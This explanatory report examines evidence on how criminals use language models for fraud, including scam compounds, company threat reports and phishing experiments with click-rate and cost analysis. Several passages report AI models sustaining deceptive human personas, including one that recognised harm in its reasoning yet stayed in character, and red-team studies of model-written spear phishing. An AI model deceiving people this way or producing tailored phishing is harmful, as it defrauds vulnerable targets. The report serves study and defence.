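# Documented harms from misuse of language models: fraud, toxic content, privacy intrusion and inequality, and their priority against catastrophic risk

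## What counts as a documented harm from a language model

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, products that combine a language model with a chat window and other tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

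People, some of them criminals, have used language models to write scam messages, produce hateful and sexually abusive text, and dig out private facts about others. Critics say the models also widen inequality. Researchers disagree about how much harm has resulted and whether it should take priority over the risk that AI will one day kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Both disagreements depend on what counts as evidence of harm.

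### Safeguards and open-weight models

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The examples include any hate speech and personal details that the developers collected from the internet and failed to filter out. In the second stage, people rate the model's replies, and further training makes it more likely to produce replies like those they rated highly.

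Safeguards are layers of measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training and train the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They can also filter the finished model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. None of these layers is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that collected more than 60,000 attacks, each of which made a leading model break its developer's rules. Such attacks have become harder over time, but they still often succeed.

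An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Most safeguards do not apply to a private copy, because the filters, monitoring and bans operate on the developer's computers. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but a skilled user can remove them with further training. The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

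Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that filtering data before training resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. Filtering also works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which limits its value against fraud. A scam email needs little beyond ordinary persuasive writing, which no developer could remove and still have a useful product. At the end of 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a criminal banned by one company can use an open-weight model instead.

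### Misuse, error and side effects

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person to harm someone else. It differs from model error, as when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, and from the side effects of wide use, as when employers hire fewer junior writers because software now does part of the work. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction, calling the three categories malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A great deal of harm is unintended. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, attributes many of today's most pressing risks to casual abuse, unsuitable deployments and well-intentioned developers.

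Fraud is misuse by definition. Toxic content and privacy intrusion can occur with or without misuse. For example, a user may ask a model for threats to send to a neighbour, but a model may also answer an innocent question with a slur. Inequality mostly does not come from misuse. An employer who ranks applicants with a biased model is usually trying to fill a vacancy, not to discriminate, and nobody intends a model to work worse in Swahili than in English.

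Several groups of researchers have drawn up taxonomies that sort harms into kinds. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) uses five categories, which run roughly from the making of a model to its effects on society and on particular professions: pre-deployment, direct output, misuse, societal and systemic, and downstream application. Of the four harms this report covers, only fraud falls under a single category.

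| Harm | Where Chen and colleagues place it |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Misuse (help with scams, social engineering) |
| Toxic content | Direct output (toxic replies); misuse (hate speech and harassment on purpose) |
| Privacy intrusion | Pre-deployment (personal data in training text); direct output (replies that reveal it); misuse (attacks that extract it) |
| Inequality | Pre-deployment (unequal computing resources); direct output (stereotypes); societal (unequal access and power); downstream (biased decisions in courts and finance) |

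Other researchers classify the same harms differently. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a list of harms drawn from Reddit posts with a taxonomy from MIT. The MIT taxonomy puts discrimination and toxic content in one domain and malicious actors in another, so a racist message that someone generated on purpose could go into either. Before comparing two totals for "misuse" or "toxicity", readers therefore need to check that cases were sorted by the same rule in both.

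### Five levels of evidence

Findings about harm also differ in how much they prove. From weakest to strongest, they show that a model can do something harmful, that someone tried to use it that way, that people were exposed, that people were hurt, and that those people would not have been hurt without the model. A scam email written by a language model can illustrate all five. Such an email is a form of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get a click, data or money. In spear phishing, the sender writes for one particular recipient.

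*A model can write the harmful text.* *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) scored 17,916 spear-phishing emails, written by five models, on eight yes-or-no qualities. More than 98% of the emails from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were rated persuasive. So were 96.3% of those from the open-weight model Gemma, but only 59.4% of its emails were rated as having a credible sender. These scores show that the text is easy to produce and that safeguards did not prevent it, but not whether any criminal wants such text or whether a real recipient, busy and perhaps suspicious, would react as the scoring predicts.

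Account bans are evidence of attempted misuse. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts belonging to fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation, translation and conversation with victims. OpenAI judged that these users intended fraud, but the bans don't show that anyone lost money. The number of bans also depends on how hard OpenAI looks, and it can't see what the same people do with a rival's chatbot or a private copy of an open-weight model.

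*People were exposed.* Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes a study of real malicious email by Wei Hao, Asaf Cidon and colleagues with the security company Barracuda Networks. They estimated that in April 2025 AI had generated 51% of spam, and 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a business contact. This is evidence of large-scale use, but weaker evidence of exposure, because the study used emails that Barracuda's systems had detected, and a detected email may never reach its reader. The AI share can also rise without people receiving more spam, if spammers who used to write their own messages now have a model write them.

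*People were hurt.* A harm is documented in the full sense when evidence shows that a person was injured and that a model played a part. If a bookkeeper gets one of these emails and pays a false invoice, the bank record and the email together prove the loss, but investigators must also show that a model wrote the text. Such proof is scarce because text seldom shows its origin and because, as Bengio and colleagues note, embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from coming forward. This under-reporting means that both fraud totals and incident databases count fewer harms than occur. Even a perfect record would not show whether the bookkeeper would have paid if a human had written the email.

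Showing that people were hurt who otherwise would not have been requires a comparison. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a language model wrote emails tailored to each person from information on the web. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Generic emails did about equally well whether people or models wrote them, so the advantage seems to come from the tailoring rather than the prose. The experiment's design is of the strongest kind, but it measured only clicks. Nobody lost money, and many people who click on a link would stop before typing in a password or approving a payment.

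The ladder measures how well a harm has been proven, so a grave harm may sit at a low level only because nobody has studied it. The ladder also fits some harms better than others. Receiving a threat or having a medical record leaked is already an injury, so the third and fourth levels are nearly the same for these harms. Inequality usually has no offender, so the second level has to mean something different, and the nearest equivalent is that an organisation used the model.

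### Attributable harm

Two quantities describe the size of a harm. Prevalence is how many people it affects in a given population and period, and severity is how badly it affects each of them. Bengio and colleagues judge that systematic data on both remain limited for AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images. Yet even good figures for both would give only the harm observed. The part that matters for judging the technology is attributable harm, the part that would not have happened without the model:

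attributable harm = harm observed − harm expected without the model

Suppose a gang sends AI-written emails to 10,000 people, and 30 of them lose $500 each. Prevalence is 0.3%, severity is $500, and the observed harm is $15,000. The harm attributable to the model depends on how many people the gang would have caught by writing the emails by hand, which the police file would not show. If it would have caught 20 people for the same sum each, the expected harm is $10,000 and the attributable harm is $5,000. If it would have caught 30, the attributable harm is zero, even though a model wrote the emails. If the gang could not write the victims' language and would have caught no one, the attributable harm is the full $15,000.

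*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out the philosophical root of this idea, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. The paper's mathematical measure cannot fall below zero, but the subtraction above can. If AI-written emails turned out to be easier to filter than the old kind, observed harm might drop below the expected level. A total may also hide a change in who is harmed, since ten people newly defrauded and ten newly spared cancel out.

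A related idea in the debate over open-weight models is marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the added risk from misuse of these models beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims such a risk to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the increase, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse, one of them on spear phishing, and found six incomplete. They note that the six may still be right, but those studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk.

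Under their definition, how much harm a model adds also depends heavily on the baseline. An open-weight model may add a good deal to fraud compared with a world without language models, but little if fraudsters can already use a closed chatbot with weak safeguards. Both answers can be right, and people who argue about the danger of a model have often assumed different baselines without noticing.

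Researchers can rarely observe how much harm would have occurred without the model. They usually estimate this with a comparison group, but chatbots spread across most of the world within a few years, so few populations remain unexposed. Comparing fraud before and after chatbots arrived does not isolate their effect either, because payment systems, policing and reporting habits changed in the same years. Comparing criminals who use chatbots with those who don't is also unreliable, because criminals did not adopt them at random. If the most capable gangs adopted them first, those gangs would steal more even if the tools did nothing. An experimenter can randomly assign participants to receive fraudulent emails written with or without a model, but cannot ethically steal from them, and so has to measure clicks instead of losses.

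For fraud, the expected harm from language models is well above zero. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the offenders the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to operations they already ran, not building new ones around it. Hao, whom Wang quotes, likewise found that attackers mainly use AI to clean up their writing and have kept their old strategies. These findings don't mean that AI adds no harm, because a better-written version of an old scam may fool people whom the clumsy one would not.

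One partial substitute is to measure uplift, which is how much better an offender does with a model than without it. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model and others with, say, only an internet search. This supplies the missing comparison for the task, but to estimate the effect on actual crime, the researcher still has to guess how many offenders would use the model and how many of their targets would fall for the result.

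### Catastrophic risk and the question of priority

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers discuss routes such as attacks with biological weapons that AI helped someone make, and AI systems that no one controls any longer, with no clear way to regain control.

The first of these routes is itself misuse, so misuse falls on both sides of the dispute over priority. The dispute also doesn't exactly follow the boundary between research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists separate risks for research on AI ethics and on AI safety. The ethics list includes misinformation and unequal benefits, while the safety list includes badly specified systems, failures in fields such as nuclear power, and misuse by outsiders. Institutions still have to decide which risks to cover. The 2025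 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most capable systems, leaving bias and privacy to other bodies but keeping scams and sexual deepfakes.

Money, skilled people and political attention are limited, so governments, companies and researchers repeatedly have to choose where to put them. The question of priority is whether the next share should go to reducing fraud, abuse, privacy intrusion and inequality, or to lowering the chance of a catastrophe. The same work may serve both aims.

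## How criminals use language models in fraud

In a romance-investment scam, a stranger courts or befriends someone online for weeks, then talks them into putting money into a fake investment. Nearly all of the work is typing, so these scams show clearly which tasks criminals hand to a language model. The most detailed account is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. It describes an industry that depends on forced labour. Crime syndicates hold trafficked workers in compounds, some of them converted casinos or apartment blocks, and make them write to victims under quotas and threats of violence. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

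Of the insiders, 115 had worked at the bottom of these organisations, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and found the five victims in a Chinese peer-support group. For safety, they took notes instead of recording, and interviewed only people who were out of danger and well enough to take part.

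They also mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that personnel officers confirmed. About 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built trust with them. The other 13% were senior people who extracted the money, laundered it, set strategy and ran the technical systems.

### First contact

Workers first message strangers in bulk, often pretending to have texted a wrong number or using a dating profile. In the first few conversations, they ask about age, job, family and experience with investing. They then drop anyone who has little money or too many doubts, because the next stage takes weeks of work.

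A language model can vary the opening message so that thousands of people don't receive the same text. Some insiders had seen syndicates try this, but it was not yet routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that automated more of this opening stage. The network advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men on social media. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, some replies were automated and others came from human scammers using ChatGPT.

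### Building trust

Over the following weeks or months, a worker writes to the target every day, posing as someone attractive, affectionate and rich. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the syndicate chose because most men wouldn't ask about the details. The worker gradually brings up investing, as friendly advice.

Criminals use models most at this stage. Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. At least three quarters of the 34 described each of three uses. Workers had the model polish their drafts, for instance into the style of an upper-class professional, and draft the next reply from the conversation so far. They also used it to translate, which let them target people who spoke Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian. Fewer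 than 35% described pilots in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once.

OpenAI's investigators found much the same uses in the accounts they banned, along with some more elaborate deceptions. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2025, scammers invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen apparent investors were discussing their trades. The scammers had produced the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in one block.

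No insider described a model running this whole stage alone. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a developer for automated access. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025 and could change as models get cheaper or police close compounds.

The compounds also use chatbots to manage their workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members used ChatGPT for fake personas and messages to targets. They also used it for job adverts that promised flights, meals and visas, and for records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual worker's circumstances, but the pattern fits what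 the trafficking survivors told Gressel and colleagues.

### Taking the money

Once the target trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who introduces a fake trading platform. The platform displays large gains and often allows a small real withdrawal to convince the target that it is legitimate. The scammers then ask for larger sums. If the victim tries to withdraw the money, they invent fees, freeze the account and claim system errors until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

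Insiders consistently described this stage as too important to leave to a machine. It is short, it calls for improvisation when a victim resists, and one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Scammers still use models to support it. The Poipet network generated images of trading screens, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. In the fake dating agency, a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing men to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. The scammers also had it compile daily reports on each victim, which included the scammers' own estimate of how much they could take in a final payment.

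In other frauds, criminals use the model after the victim has paid. Newsbytes.PH, summarising a Microsoft fraud report, describes sham online shops whose customer-service chatbots stall buyers with excuses. This can delay chargebacks, which reverse a buyer's card payment.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT, but they were not a random sample of scam workers. They were found through charities and survivor networks, which know people who escaped or were rescued, and those people may have worked in different compounds from the ones who remain inside. If the sample had been random, the result would imply that at least nine in ten scam workers used ChatGPT. The study also provides little evidence about fraudsters who work alone or outside Southeast Asia.

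The 87% figure needs more caution than it usually gets because it comes from one division of one company in one country, and it measures the share of staff who hold conversations, not the share a model could replace. Gressel and colleagues call this work readily susceptible to automation, citing its scripted nature and a seven-day trial in which volunteers came to trust a model more than a human partner. The forecast is reasonable, but the interviews showed people using chatbots as writing aids.

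### Old methods and new abilities

OpenAI believes that offenders who add AI to their existing operations mainly gain speed and scale. In October 2025 it reported that most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, so other companies' cases are a useful check on it.

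Industry reports mostly agree that the methods are old. Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026) finds that phishing and impersonation remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale and personalisation. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* lists four current trends: fake login pages that capture passwords, cryptocurrency schemes, malicious finance apps and callers who pose as police. Google does not say that any of these relies on a language model, although scammers may well use one to write the messages.

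Whether AI gives offenders new abilities is harder to settle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most difficult case for OpenAI's view. A Chinese app studio used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build more than 20 dating apps and play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make live video calls, which the model couldn't do. Users paid to refill a limited allowance of messages and matches, so the conversations themselves brought in money and the fraud needed no senior specialist to take over at the end.

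In this case, a model ran the trust-building stage by itself, which none of the insiders had seen. Anthropic found that the case involved no new technique but was much larger in scale than a 2025 case in which someone had offered other scammers a bot that wrote dating messages.

Anthropic puts the personas' traffic at about 2.36 million messages over the two weeks. A person typing one message a minute for a twelve-hour shift would write 720 a day, so the same output would take roughly 234 people. The Myanmar division had about 260 doing this kind of work. A syndicate could therefore have produced the same volume with forced labour, which supports OpenAI's view, but the studio did it without a compound that police could raid.

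Whether language models give criminals new abilities also depends on whether one means the syndicate or the individual worker. A syndicate could always hire someone who wrote good Italian, but with a model, a worker in Myanmar who speaks no Italian can now run a romance scam on a widow in Milan.

The evidence against OpenAI's view is stronger for hacking, which supplies fraudsters with stolen passwords and card numbers. In November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malicious software that uses AI while it runs. By May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had identified a criminal group with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and Google believes the group developed the attack with AI. The change was smaller for deception. In February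 2026, GTIG was still describing productivity gains in social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access.

Anthropic goes further than Google, arguing that single operators now sustain hacking campaigns against many victims that a year earlier would have required a skilled team. One of its examples is a French-speaking criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. For an individual like this, the distinction between speed and ability makes little sense, because a job that once needed a team was out of reach.

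OpenAI's description fits the conversational side of fraud well, but the technical side less well. Cheaper scams can still claim more victims, but only if scammers can reach them. OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the choice of distribution method, such as paid adverts or bulk text messages, matters significantly to a scam's success, however much AI the operation uses.

### What company reports leave out

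AI companies, including OpenAI, cannot see what offenders do with other companies' models, and some offenders combine several. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another developer's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model for profile pictures. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, but it could not confirm whether they did. If the more careful offenders switch to open-weight models first, company reports will increasingly describe the less careful ones.

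The reports also don't show how many offenders a company missed. Much of what scammers ask for seems innocent, such as a translation or a friendly reply. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that Meta, OpenAI and Google offer to developers on 250 invented romance-scam dialogues, which covered only first contact and trust-building. Meta's filter flagged only 2% of the romance dialogues, compared with 97.6% of a set of tax scams that used threats and urgency. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues, but always for the wrong reason. In one case it classified a fond joke about awkwardness as harassment. The test is a little unfair to OpenAI and Google because their filters mainly detect toxic language, not fraud. Company investigators can also look beyond single messages by comparing accounts and following tips, such as the lead from WhatsApp that started the Poipet investigation.

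Safeguards inside the model can fail in the same way. The app studio's personas had instructions never to disclose that they were automated. When Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona to maintain and repeatedly asked whether they were AI, none of the replies disclosed that they were. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges it sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

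The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only political campaigns and has no fraud cases. A change in the number of scams from one report to the next would therefore reflect editorial choices as much as crime.

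The figures for money are weaker still. OpenAI describes the fake dating agency as likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but in the same report's impact assessment it says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Both claims rest mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify, and workers who face punishment for missing a quota have good reason to exaggerate. The evidence in the Poipet case is similarly uncertain, with hundreds of possible targets and unconfirmed mentions of people who lost thousands of dollars. Microsoft's much larger figure of $4 billion counts fraud attempts that it stopped in a year, so it does not measure victims' losses.

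Police can fill part of this gap, because victims report to them and they can follow payments. In one case, OpenAI and the FBI both described the same scam. OpenAI banned accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as American law firms and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to forge papers such as a New York bar membership card. The FBI had issued a public alert about the scam, and its officials warned that it preyed on vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. The alert is independent evidence that the scam reached the public, but the evidence that the scammers used ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people who run romance-investment scams, so cases with both kinds of evidence are likely to stay rare.

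## Experiments on whether language models make fraud more effective

Unlike company reports and police files, experiments compare fraud attempts made with and without language models, though they count clicks or other harmless actions instead of losses. In the email trials so far, messages written by models have drawn more clicks than generic phishing emails, but no more than emails written by a skilled person. The model-written messages cost a few cents each.

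### Tailored emails to university staff

The largest trial of AI-tailored phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, took place during a routine security exercise at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Stefan Czybik and colleagues sent one email to each of 7,741 employees and counted how many opened the link. Web searches for the employees' email addresses turned up public information on 4,010 of them. Most of these people received an email tailored to them by language models. Another 100 received one tailored by a researcher, and 600 received a generic email as a control. The other 3,731 employees received generic emails, half written by a person and half by a model.

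| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives the click rate for AI-personalised emails as 10.0%, because it divides their clicks by emails sent but divides clicks on the other emails by emails delivered. It also reports that personalisation raised clicks by a factor of 2.74, which can be reached only by adding the researcher's 99 emails to the AI's. Together they drew 354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries, or 10.8%, against 3.9% for all generic emails. The click rate for the AI's emails alone was 2.6 times the generic rate.

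Even 2.6 is too high, because it compares different kinds of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who clicked on only 3.6%. The 600 controls are a fairer comparison, because the researchers chose them at random from staff who did have public information. They clicked on 32 of the 547 generic emails that reached them, or 5.9%. Compared with that rate, AI personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 1.2 and 2.5.

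Part of that gain may come from the subject of the emails. The generic ones asked staff to reset a password or fill in a survey, while the personalised ones mostly made offers such as conference invitations and research collaborations. A fraudster could send everyone at a university a conference invitation without using AI. Subject matters a great deal in phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which a warning about course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, against an average of 13.3% across all the emails tested.

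Other features of the trial probably made the AI look weaker than it would be in a real attack. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had been told not to click. The models were small open-weight ones, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that ran on a single graphics processor. The researchers let their emails bypass the university's spam filter, which would normally inflate the results, but when they tested the filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

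The 24.2% rate for human personalisation is less certain than the other rates. One senior researcher, an expert on phishing, wrote all 100 emails and spent seven minutes on each. With only 24 clicks, the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, though even the bottom of that range is well above the models' rates.

### Student volunteers and expert-written emails

A smaller trial found no such gap between models and people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, with a $5 gift card as the reward. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups. The published percentages imply the following counts:

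| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, a journal version published in June 2026, reports the same rates for the same 101 people, so the two publications count as one experiment.

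Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts. But the experts wrote a single message for their whole group, offering research jobs to students of any subject, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The result is therefore little evidence of how the AI compares with an expert who studies each target. In Braunschweig, the AI did worse than such an expert. The groups were also so small that the true rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

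The advantage over the control group is too large to be due to chance, but it depends on a weak control. The researchers started with spam from their own inboxes and, because mail programs kept blocking it, toned it down until it got through. The experts' single template shows that a criminal with ordinary skill could have written something better.

### Why click rates run from 10% to 54%

The AI's emails drew clicks from 10% of people in the German trial, held in Braunschweig, and 54% of the student volunteers in the other trial. The weaker models used in the German trial can't be the main reason for this gap, because human-written emails show a similar one. The researcher's tailored emails drew clicks from 24% of people in Braunschweig, while the experts' template drew clicks from 54% of the student volunteers.

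How the participants were recruited probably explains more. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, and they had just been trained to spot phishing. The students had signed up for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers and not be suspicious of them. They had also told the researchers where and what they studied, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person online. Many of the emails then offered them research work, which students often want.

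Small samples add uncertainty but cannot explain the whole gap. With 14 clicks from 26 people, the true rate for that kind of volunteer could be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The AI's measured advantage also depends on the choice of control. Its emails drew clicks at more than four times the rate of the adapted spam, 1.8 times the rate of generic emails to similar staff, and the same rate as the experts' template.

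Neither trial shows how often the general public would click. The closest evidence on a more vulnerable group comes from *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), in which 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on at least one AI-written phishing email. The study included no human-written emails for comparison.

### Which personal details persuade people

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 American workers to compare four levels of personal detail in emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each worker. At the lowest level, the model had only the person's workplace. The next levels added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project.

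Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest, and it relied on facts the participants had supplied themselves. A fraudster would have to find a coworker's name and the subject of a current project, and many people's projects are not described online.

Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and no link worked, so the percentages don't predict how often people would click on real phishing emails. The reasons people gave are more useful. Of 329 comments about personal details, about a third were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. One person received an email about lesson plans, though their job didn't involve any. Details that fit someone's work make an email more believable, but a mistake can reveal that it is phishing.

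This may help explain an unexpected result from Braunschweig. The staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on AI-personalised emails, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with the least. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it more and kept slightly fewer of the specific facts, which may be a weakness of small models in particular. Another possible explanation is that people with large public profiles, such as professors, get more unwanted invitations and have learned to ignore them.

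### The cost of an extra click

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or roughly 3 cents each. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents each for theirs. With these costs and the click rates above, one can estimate what a fraudster would gain by sending 10,000 AI-personalised emails instead of the comparison email.

| Comparison | Clicks, comparison email | Clicks, AI email | Extra clicks | Cost of AI emails | Cost per extra click |
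|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, published rates | 390 | 1,000 | 610 | $300 | 49 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues, similar staff only | 585 | 1,039 | 454 | $300 | 66 cents |
| Heiding and colleagues, against the control | 1,154 | 5,385 | 4,231 | $400 | 9 cents |
| Heiding and colleagues, against the experts | 5,417 | 5,385 | none | $400 | no gain |

The second row is the most reliable because it compares similar people and draws on thousands of emails. The rows from the student trial extrapolate from about 50 volunteers and mainly show how much the result depends on the comparison chosen.

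A skilled person would get more clicks than the model from the same list, but at a much higher cost. Writing 10,000 emails at seven minutes each takes 1,167 hours, which would cost about $6,400 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations. If the Braunschweig rate of 24.2% held, the emails would bring 1,839 more clicks than generic ones, at about $3.50 per extra click. A fraudster with an unlimited supply of addresses would do better with the model, but one with a short list of rich targets might still prefer the person.

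These costs exclude building an automated system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours, worth about $16,000 at an American engineer's wage. Including that expense in the cost of a single batch of 10,000 emails would raise the cost of each extra click in the second row from 66 cents to about $36. Clicks are cheap for fraudsters who send far more than 10,000 emails, or who buy or copy someone else's system.

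### Why a click is not a loss

In both email trials, people who clicked went straight to a page run by the researchers. Real targets would have to take a further step, and a bank or an employer's security system might still stop them. Some people also click out of curiosity, and the Braunschweig researchers had to ask staff not to open links even if they recognised the exercise.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks bring in money, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing. The share of clicks that lead to a sale there ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries, with a median of 2.35%. Applied to the 454 extra clicks in the second row, the lowest, median and highest rates give 3, 11 and 36 additional victims. This range is far wider than the gap between the competing estimates of the AI's effect on clicks, so better email experiments alone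 would not establish how much money AI-written phishing takes.

The calculation also assumes that extra clicks are worth as much as the others. They may be worth less if a tempting invitation attracts people who then refuse to enter a password. Czybik and colleagues point out that one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's network. Generic emails that draw hundreds of clicks have probably already given the attacker that access, so personalisation adds little. It matters more when the attacker has only a few targets, or when each victim pays separately.

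### Trust over a week of conversation

A romance scam depends on weeks of conversation, which an email trial can't test. Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed scam workers about their use of chatbots, ran an experiment on the conversation stage. They told volunteers they were studying how people form relationships online and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was a system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed the same general plan for building trust. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

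Of the 32 people who began, 22 finished. Of those 22, 46% (about ten people) installed the app that the AI suggested, and 18% (about four) installed the one that the human suggested. The participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Several described it as kind or a good listener.

The numbers are too small to support much confidence in the difference. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the significance test depends only on those who did what one partner asked but not the other. With about ten installations for the AI and four for the human, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if nobody complied with the human alone. The AI also suggested a productivity app while the human suggested a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other.

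The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and real scammers with months of practice and a quota to meet might have done better. The volunteers also had to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. The experiment does show that a model from early 2025 could pose as a friend for seven days without most volunteers noticing. Once they learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which, but by then they had a reason to look for signs.

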